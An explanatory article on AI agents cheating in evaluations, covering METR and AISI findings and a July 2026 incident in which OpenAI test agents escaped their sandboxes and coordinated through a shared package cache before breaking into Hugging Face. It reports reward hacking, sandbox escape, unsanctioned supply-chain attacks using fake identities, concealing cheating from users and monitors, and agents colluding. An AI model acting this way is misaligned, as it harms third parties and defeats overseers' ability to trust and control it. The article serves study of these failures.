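# Independent investigations of AI agent collaboration and cheating in evaluations

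## AI agents, automated tests and the evaluators who check them

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many actions toward a task. The companies that build these models test them by giving them sets of tasks and counting how many they complete. Such a set is called an evaluation, or a benchmark if many developers use it. Some agents pass by cheating, which makes the score unreliable. Cheating did more serious damage in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their closed environment, wrote to one another on an improvised message board, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of the research organisation METR and the chief scientist of another, Redwood Research, then examined the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI.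 Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Investigators count each run of a model as a separate agent. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board appear to have been runs of only two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an unreleased research model that did most of the work.

### One test run and its possible endings

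Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can repair software. It asks the model, acting as an agent, to fix a small program that sorts a shop's invoices by date but puts some in the wrong order. The developer puts the program in a sandbox, a closed computer environment where the agent can open files and run commands but is not meant to reach anything outside. A scorer, which can be an ordinary program or an AI model, decides whether the agent passed. In this case, the scorer is an ordinary program that runs twenty batches of invoices through the repaired code and compares the output with a file of correct answers.

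Before it acts, the model writes out some reasoning, called the chain of thought. For example, it might write that the misplaced invoices all date from the first twelve days of a month, so the code may be confusing the day with the month. Then the agent opens a file, the tool returns the contents, and the model reasons again. The transcript is the record of all this, from the first reasoning to the last tool output. Most transcripts in the July investigation were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

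The agent solves the task if it corrects the line that swaps day and month and the program then passes all twenty batches. It fails if it changes something else and runs out of time with only fourteen passed. It could also find the answer file, which somebody left readable, and rewrite the program to recognise each batch and print the stored answer. The scorer would then record the same pass as for an honest repair, even though the program still could not sort invoices.

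Cheating means getting, or trying to get, a passing score in a way that the task forbids or its designers did not intend. An agent that searches for the answer file has cheated even if it never finds the file and scores zero. Researchers also call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) uses the term for earning the reward in any way other than doing the task as its designers intended.

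Evaluators cannot tell from the score whether an agent made the repair or cheated, but they usually can from the transcript. The chain of thought often makes this easy, because a model may write openly that it is about to copy the answers.

If the person who typed the answer file for the same test got one date wrong, no honest repair could pass. An agent that worked this out and reported the fault would get the same zero as an agent that did nothing, and only an agent that cheated could score above zero. Evaluators call this an impossible task. Such tasks usually result from a mistake or an oversight, and ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, contains a great many of them.

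### How ExploitGym works

A vulnerability is a fault in a program, and an exploit uses that fault to make the program do something its owner never allowed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn a vulnerability into an exploit, which is hard even for specialists. Its 898 tasks come from real software: 520 from ordinary programs and libraries, 185 from V8 (the JavaScript engine inside Chromium-based browsers) and 193 from the Linux kernel.

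In each task, the agent receives the target program and its source code, a description of one vulnerability, and an input that triggers it. It does not normally receive the patch that fixed the vulnerability. A copy of the target runs on a separate machine or in a separate container, and the agent can send it input and request a reset if it breaks. That environment also holds a flag, which is secret data that the agent cannot read with its own permissions. To get the flag, the agent must make the target run commands that the agent chooses, so a correct flag is good evidence of a break-in.

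The flag is weaker evidence that the agent broke in through the specified vulnerability. Old software tends to have several faults, and some are easier to use than the one in the task. Wang and his co-authors therefore added an AI judge that reads the whole transcript and decides whether the agent used the intended fault. A run counts as a success only if the agent captures the flag and the judge approves the run.

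The second check changes the results a good deal. With standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as successes. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, captured 210, of which 120 counted. More often, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the intended one and switched to it, but sometimes it decided that the specified vulnerability was unproductive and looked for an entirely new one. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of skill, which it surely is, though it was not the assigned task. Whether to call it cheating depends on what the agent has been told. OpenAI's instructions in July explicitly restricted agents to the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

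ExploitGym compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 runs and the other on 56. This is a good result, but the sample is small. It also assumes that the transcripts are truthful, since judges of this kind have little other evidence.

Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers behind the ExploitGym benchmark, told Doan and Anderson that his group had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built in a way to detect them (*Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*). He said models had cheated on ExploitGym before, but had stayed within the sandbox and the material the test provided.

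OpenAI's July version differed from the published one in several ways. It had no judge, so a correct flag was enough, although the agents did not know this. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, it said that agents in the sandbox had no network access except to install software packages through an internal service. That service was Artifactory, a package repository that all the supposedly separate agents shared.

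### Where the impossible tasks come from

Many of ExploitGym's vulnerabilities come from fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program malformed input until it fails. Google runs a fuzzing service for open-source software, and this service is the main source of the 520 tasks on ordinary programs. A crash proves that a fault exists, but not that an attacker can use the fault to do more than repeat the crash.

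In the July runs, for example, one agent concluded that the bug specified in its task could not lead to the flag, because the rest of the target program never uses the data an attacker could write through that bug.

Impossible tasks are hard to remove beforehand because the obvious way to prove that a task is possible is to solve it, and the benchmark exists because these tasks are so hard to solve. A few of the sources do supply proof. For example, kernelCTF, a Google programme for Linux kernel exploits, provides faults that somebody has already exploited. Many other tasks have no known working solution. Wang's team admit in their limitations that some vulnerabilities may not be exploitable, but say one benefit of having no published solutions is that models cannot have memorised them.

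It is also unsafe to trust an agent that declares its task impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early in the published tests because they judged the fault unexploitable, and without known solutions it is hard to tell how often they were right. GPT-5.4 received a V8 fault that looked equally unexploitable, because the sample input crashed only a debugging build of the engine and produced a harmless error message on the ordinary build. The model still developed the fault into a working exploit, with several standard defences turned off.

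Every figure for the share of impossible tasks is therefore uncertain. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's authors estimate it at about 30–40%. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a Substack post, they gave an equivalent estimate by email, that 60–70% of tasks are solvable in the standard configuration, where the usual security defences are off. The post adds that OpenAI may have run the harder configuration with defences on, which would probably make many more tasks impossible.

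OpenAI's figure is lower. Across all its internal attempts, no model has produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If 30% of the tasks, or about 269, are impossible, then at least 71 of those must also have been solved. The missing judge may explain this. If OpenAI counted every correct flag, a task that was impossible through the specified vulnerability could still count as solved because an agent got in another way. The stricter published experiments produced only 239 successes across all models and time limits. The 30% estimate may also be too high, and OpenAI's 198 will include some tasks that are very hard but possible. Whether a task is impossible or just very hard may make little difference to an agent in the middle of a run, since in both cases the permitted route has yielded nothing and the agent has budget left to try others.

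### The outside evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests models or investigates their behaviour. Three of them matter most for this subject.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures how much agents can do on their own. It is best known for its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Donations fund METR. Its standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an assessment of this kind, and it took none from OpenAI in 2026, though it accepts free credits for running the company's models.

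Redwood Research, also a nonprofit in Berkeley, gets most of its funding from philanthropic grants. Much of its work is on what it calls AI control, or how a company could use a model safely even if the model were working against it. Its researchers are therefore familiar with concealment and collusion between agents.

The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests leading companies' models, sometimes before release. It had no part in the METR and Redwood investigation, but it has studied cheating by models in its own evaluations.

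None of the three depends on fees from the companies whose models it examines, but they all rely on those companies for access to unreleased models and internal records. Relying on them for access is harder to avoid than relying on them for fees.

### What each kind of document can tell a reader

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card covering the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. The company chooses the tests and writes the text, including any passage on an outsider's findings. The card describes the model as the company understood it at release, so it contains little about problems that appear later.

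In an incident report, a company explains what happened, why its controls failed and what it will change. OpenAI's report covers events from May 2026 onward and ends with a plan of action. The company has the fullest records, but also an obvious interest in how the events are presented. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own post-mortem on July 29. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found this post-mortem the more technical of the two, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems.

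An outsider's evaluation of a model is an experiment in which the evaluator chooses the tasks and conditions and can repeat the test if the result looks odd. The ExploitGym paper comes close to being an outside evaluation. Its academic authors designed the benchmark and the method, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have employees among the co-authors, and the companies arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

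Outsiders who investigate an incident study something that has already happened, in conditions that nobody designed for study. They rely on surviving records and whatever the company provides, on terms they negotiate with it. The METR and Redwood report is an investigation of this kind. It can explain what particular agents did and wrote during one week in July in far more detail than an evaluation normally offers, but it cannot establish how often the same models would behave that way elsewhere. The investigators did not set out to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

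### The July 2026 incident in dates

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, after a short pause to deal with an earlier compromise of Artifactory. Agents set up the message board on July 8 and entered Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found the first evidence of this on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21. OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation came out on August 26.

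## What outside evaluators found in tests they ran themselves

Well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside evaluators knew that agents cheat. METR reported in 2025 that leading models were exploiting faults in its tests, and a year later it could no longer give one OpenAI model a reliable score because of such cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that it had found cheating in every model it checked.

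### How evaluators catch cheating

The simplest way to detect cheating is to read the transcript. This is slow when one transcript can run to millions of tokens, but evaluators still do a lot of it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, to make sure cheating has not inflated the scores.

Evaluators can also hide part of the test. Suppose the developer in the invoice example keeps a twenty-first batch on another machine. A program that only prints stored answers would pass the twenty batches and fail the hidden one. A genuine but flawed repair might fail it too, so somebody still has to read the transcript to tell the two apart. The method also stops working if the agent finds the hidden part, and some agents search for it.

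When there are hundreds of runs, evaluators use a second model to read them. AISI built a monitor of this kind, which reads an agent's reasoning and actions and labels both the whole run and individual steps. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much it missed, they then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It probably still misses some, so AISI treats the cheating rates measured with it as lower bounds.

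The tasks in that study resemble those in ExploitGym, with a flag to find and rules about which systems the agent may attack. AISI counted a run as cheating if the agent broke those rules as a shortcut to its goal. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat.

GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, chance could move a rate of 14% by about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real if AISI ran both about equally often.

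AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It concludes that capability alone does not determine how often a model cheats, and that how a company trains the model matters a good deal. That seems plausible, but five models from two companies are limited evidence. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models mostly cheated by attacking other systems or searching the internet for solutions, while the Claude models tended to get around the sandbox's restrictions.

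AISI tried asking the models whether they had cheated, which would take much less work, but they did not reliably admit it. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and often acknowledged an action but called it permitted. In some cases, they may have misunderstood the rules.

The chain of thought is more useful but incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much it reasons before each action, and in 87% of the cases where it cheated, it wrote no reasoning for that action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning included the question of whether a step would be cheating, and the model took the step anyway.

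The trade outlet Forkast reports that AISI also tested monitors on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that monitors shown only the model's actions were much less reliable than those also shown its reasoning. In its summaries for the user, the model often played down its cheating or left it out, though it had called the same strategy cheating in its chain of thought. An evaluator who can read the raw reasoning can therefore catch a lot of cheating that a customer would miss.

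In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The agent wrote a program, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The first sign of the attempt was a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against a less carefully built system.

### Why the scoring rule matters

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to count it in their results. The effect of this choice is easiest to see in the time horizon, which METR calculates from a fitted curve.

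Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take a skilled human longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t hours. The 50% time horizon is h, and the slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Because the logarithms are to base 2, each doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount. With a slope of 0.6, a model with an 8-hour horizon would complete about 35% of 16-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks.

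In a hypothetical set of 100 runs on an 8-hour task, 40 pass honestly, 20 pass by cheating and 40 fail. The success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% (40 out of 80) if the evaluator excludes them, and 60% if they count as passes.

To turn a success rate into a horizon, one can rearrange the curve:

h = t · 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

At 50% the logarithm is zero, so the horizon is simply 8 hours. At 40% the logarithm is about −0.41. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives −0.68, and 8 times 2 to the power −0.68 is about 5 hours. At 60% the signs flip and the answer is about 13 hours. The same agent, with the same 100 transcripts, thus has a horizon of 5, 8 or 13 hours. (A real calculation would use tasks of many lengths and estimate the slope from the data.)

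METR normally counts cheats as failures, which stops a model from gaining by them. But some of the 20 cheating agents might have solved the task honestly if they had kept trying, so the 5-hour estimate may understate what the model can do. Dropping the runs assumes that the agents that cheated would otherwise have done about as well as the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting cheats as passes measures how good the model is at getting a passing score, which may interest someone who studies hacking but is weak evidence of whether the model can do the work.

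Mistakes in detecting cheats change the result. If the evaluator misses 5 of the 20 cheats, it counts them as honest passes. Under METR's usual rule, the success rate then rises from 40% to 45%, and the horizon from 5 hours to a little over 6.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had this problem on a much larger scale with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model before its release, using the raw chain of thought, and published the results on June 26. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

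In one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats.

| How the evaluator counts cheats | Invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
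|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 5 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs dropped) | 8 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As passes | 13 hours | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The gap is much wider than in the invented example because the curve flattens near the top. With the same slope of 0.6, a model that passed 90% of its 8-hour runs would have a horizon of about 100 hours. At 95%, it would be about 240 hours. Those five percentage points add 140 hours to the estimate, though nobody has watched the model do a task anywhere near that long. A few cheats on the longest tasks can raise the estimate this much if the model already does well on the shorter ones. However, dropping the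 cheats left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

If one figure has to be used, 11.3 hours is the most sensible. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But its interval is also wide, and it still depends on METR having found the cheats.

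An earlier OpenAI model may have had a milder version of the problem. In *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, Smith reports that GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if exploits count. The article is labeled as AI-generated, so these figures call for some caution.

To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, METR fell back on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This approach is reasonable, but it makes an outside judgement depend partly on the company's own numbers, which cheating can also inflate.

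METR also found the cheating partly reassuring, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring had picked up incidents and passed them on. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR largely accepts the objection that open misbehaviour is the easy kind to catch. It says it could become more worried if future models appeared much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents from OpenAI already included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR does not think an outside test before release can settle the matter, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

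### Incidents from four companies

AI companies also use agents for their own research and engineering, and test suites show only part of how those agents behave. In May 2026 METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It covers February 16 to March 16. These agents often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what they do.

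METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both. It drew them from public documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and cheating in its own tests. METR graded the incidents on two scales, which it explained in its June 2026 progress report. One measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or bypassing a safeguard. The other measures what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to a user, erasing evidence or choosing an approach because it was less likely to attract notice. In one case, an agent designed an exploit to delete itself after running so that a check of the files would find nothing, and in another, an agent faked a screenshot.

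About 25 of the 44 incidents involved deception, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made digest of METR's report. Even if that count is right, it shows that agents sometimes deceive people but not how often, because there is no count of ordinary runs to compare it with. The list also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Successful deception would tend to be missing, though people may report lies more readily than harmless oversteps because lies are more striking.

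According to URIBurner's account of the report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Secure AI Now also gives 16%, for what it calls the hardest tasks. Suppose a model appears to pass half of its 8-hour runs, and 16% of those passes are cheats. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate is 42%, and with a slope of 0.6 its 50% time horizon falls from 8 hours to about 5.5.

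This 16% is not comparable with the 8% to 14% that AISI found. METR divided cheating runs by successful runs, while AISI divided attempts to cheat by all runs, including those where the agent made no progress. In the invented example, the 20 cheating runs are 20% of all 100 runs but a third of the 60 passes. The share among passes is more useful to people who rely on an agent's finished work. Anyone worried about what agents might do to nearby computers needs the share among all runs, because a failed attack can still do harm.

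### AISI's test on the live internet

On the morning of July 28, 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff checked the agent's activity and found it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI published its *Incident Report* on August 4.

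AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had done in its own tests earlier that month. AISI put each agent in a sandbox that cut it off from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and none needed to, because they already had internet access.

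In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious series of actions was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. An agent running Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

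One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI's agents had done something similar earlier that month on a far larger scale.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. But some agents picked up what others had left behind, and AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so the true uncertainty is wider than that.

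The overall rate also combines models with very different results. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). AISI found none in the remaining 44 runs, which used five other models. If the runs are again treated as independent, the interval would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and from almost zero to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 looks worse, but we can't tell by how much from this test because the agents borrowed so much from each other.

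AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The prompt also identified the networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI, but it did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell a model with alignment training (training meant to make it follow its developers' intentions and rules) to leave real people alone.

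The conditions also affect what the 8% measures. A cyber classifier sits outside the model and blocks certain requests or outputs, so switching it off does not remove what the model learned in training about acceptable behaviour. The rate is therefore some evidence of how often these models overstep when the task is hard, the internet is open and no filter stops them. It is not an estimate of how often the public versions would do so, because their filters might block the same attempts and most users do not set them hacking tasks. It is also an imperfect measure of intent, because AISI had mixed evidence about when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and could not be certain.

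A second outside testing firm reported similar cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI planned to have METR independently review its own incident. On October 23, AISI published another post on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

After July, AISI could hardly repeat the experiment on the live internet, so for its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra it built a simulation in which an agent could attempt the same sort of supply-chain attack without reaching anyone real. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. It therefore started with evidence that the permitted routes had failed.

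GPT-6 Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never managed it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports these figures, which AISI published on September 28. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The percentages count only completed attacks, so the share of runs in which a model took some forbidden step must be at least as high.

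AISI then changed the instructions to restrict the agent to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Clearer instructions therefore did not fully prevent the attacks, which weakens the excuse for the agents' behavior in July, when nobody had told them how to use the internet.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking could be an improvement in ordinary use, where a person might say no. But many agents work for hours with no person watching, and asking is not a real check if the agent takes an automated reply as consent.

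AISI considers the study's main weakness to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could raise or lower the rate, since an agent that suspects a test may behave more carefully than usual, or may go further because it thinks nobody can get hurt. From its transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

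OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary coding work gave nearly the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks, while AISI saw a completed attack in nearly 3 of every 10 runs. The results can both be true because most coding work gives an agent little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI chose a situation in which earlier models had misbehaved. Astra may well misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary work and more often when it is stuck on a hard hacking task.

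Starting from known incidents is an efficient way to find the same failures in a new model, but it does little to uncover failures that no earlier model has shown. AISI calls how to find those an urgent and open technical question.

### Tests published since October 2026

METR expanded its old test suite to address its limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and concede in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update, released on November 20, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

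In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Progress remained fast on work that a program can check. Having a person judge the work removes the automatic scorer that an agent might exploit, but human judging is slow, and the agent can still try to mislead the person.

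On December 1 AISI published a test of AI agents on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, but not how to do it. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

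AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards. Automated endpoint protection was running, but there was no human or AI security team to respond to the attack. An unintended fault in the network's router also let the agents pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into its outward-facing computers.

Exploiting that mistake would fit METR's definition of cheating, since it improves the result by using a bug in the test environment. AISI instead reported it as a caveat, saying that it gave the agents a better starting position than intended. That seems fair, because the agents were not told to take any particular route, and real networks also have badly configured routers. But it is unclear how much of the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from skill against strong defences, and how much from finding AISI's mistake.

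## How the agents cooperated in the July 2026 incident

OpenAI meant to keep its ExploitGym agents apart. From July 7, it launched tens of thousands of them, each in its own sandbox with its own task. But they all shared Artifactory, which does not hide one user's activity from another. An agent that looked through Artifactory's cache of downloaded files could see what other agents had fetched.

### From a request for help to a message board

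Agents usually began exploring Artifactory because they were stuck. Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to one agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had found that the permissions it needed to install packages also let it create folders in the cache, and it spent hours testing whether this would help it cheat. About seven hours after that discovery, it concluded that its task was impossible. By then it had also noticed the other agents, and it reasoned that some of them might have the same task. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, it created a folder whose name was a request for help.

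This is like leaving notes for colleagues by naming empty folders on a shared drive. The name began with two z's, as did almost every later message. Wijk and his co-authors believe the agents did this because their usual tool listed the cache in reverse alphabetical order, which put these names first.

The request gave little more than the name of the bug and the fact that nothing in the program used its output. A person would probably have been baffled by it, but other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, possibly because they were runs of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had started this. It wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

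A few agents in the same set of runs had begun exchanging messages in another part of Artifactory about five hours earlier, and OpenAI's agents had used similar boards in training since May. But PHASEONE10841's board soon attracted far more agents.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that they could work out their flags from public information about ExploitGym, without breaking into anything. Another agent later took the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the one worked out this way. Wijk and colleagues say that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. These flags would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI was not running a judge like the one in the published benchmark. The agents expected such a judge to reject the flags, so most of their later cooperation was an attempt to get past it.

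### Who joined and what they wrote

About 1,200 agents had taken part by the end of July 13, at most around one in twenty of those OpenAI launched if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 or more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of the benchmark that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents whose tasks were going well had less reason to search Artifactory, so the board is a poor guide to how often agents would take part in ordinary runs.

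The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and his co-authors sorted most of the messages by their opening words, with these results for July 7 to 13:

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination (plans, assignments, holds) | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

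The 37,000 in the top row includes replies, greetings and simple acknowledgements, so it is not a count of ideas. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, when most agents were still trying to solve their own tasks. Over the following days the agents increasingly shared findings, mostly about ways to cheat.

The agents also shared at least 5,161 files that week, mostly compressed archives. A folder name can hold only a short text, so agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted every piece as a separate entry. Many agents had scripts to send and reassemble the pieces. As a result, files took up more than 970,000 entries and made up most of the board's raw traffic.

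### Names, mailboxes and holds

Agents posted under handles, many of which combined part of a task name or number with a few letters. A handle usually belonged to one agent throughout. A typical message named the sender and recipient, gave the time, and ended with a label for the recipient to use in its reply. There were 24,778 messages that addressed or answered a particular agent, according to a strict rule that probably misses many cases.

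In one exchange, an agent working on an image decoder asked another for an exploit it seemed to have. The second agent replied that its exploit was for different software, but offered to review the first agent's work if the first sent the exact version and some test results. Agents with identical tasks looked for one another and formed teams. A few agents bargained, for example by offering to run a background process for another agent in return for the same favour, but most helped without asking for anything back.

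By the evening of July 9, the board's top-level list had grown to about 14 megabytes, making the board hard to use. One agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and announced it on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same trouble and apparently came up with the same idea independently. Within minutes it tried to leave a reply in the mailbox of 23619B, an agent with the same task, but 23619B didn't have one. About five hours after that, 23619B wrote to 23619E's mailbox, and by July 11 23619B had set up its own.

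The idea then spread as agents copied one another. One agent's reasoning shows it inspecting another's new mailbox and deciding to set up a similar one, which eventually held 124 entries. By July 13, the agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

The agents also needed rules for things they shared, such as stolen credentials and files in the cache, because one careless agent could ruin the work of many. An agent could claim a job or resource as its "owner". Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and STOP or VETO to block a proposed step.

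The agents sometimes cooperated well. One team had placed a modified target program in the cache and agreed that only agent B should write to it. The program then disappeared, and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed the plan. B later returned and thanked D for taking over. Another agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and did not send the email after receiving a veto.

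In other cases the rules had little effect. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another found that somebody had overwritten a shared repository despite its HOLD, so a job it had planned would now run the wrong code. OpenAI quotes a complaint from the board that one agent was blocking a shared queue and had ignored requests to pause.

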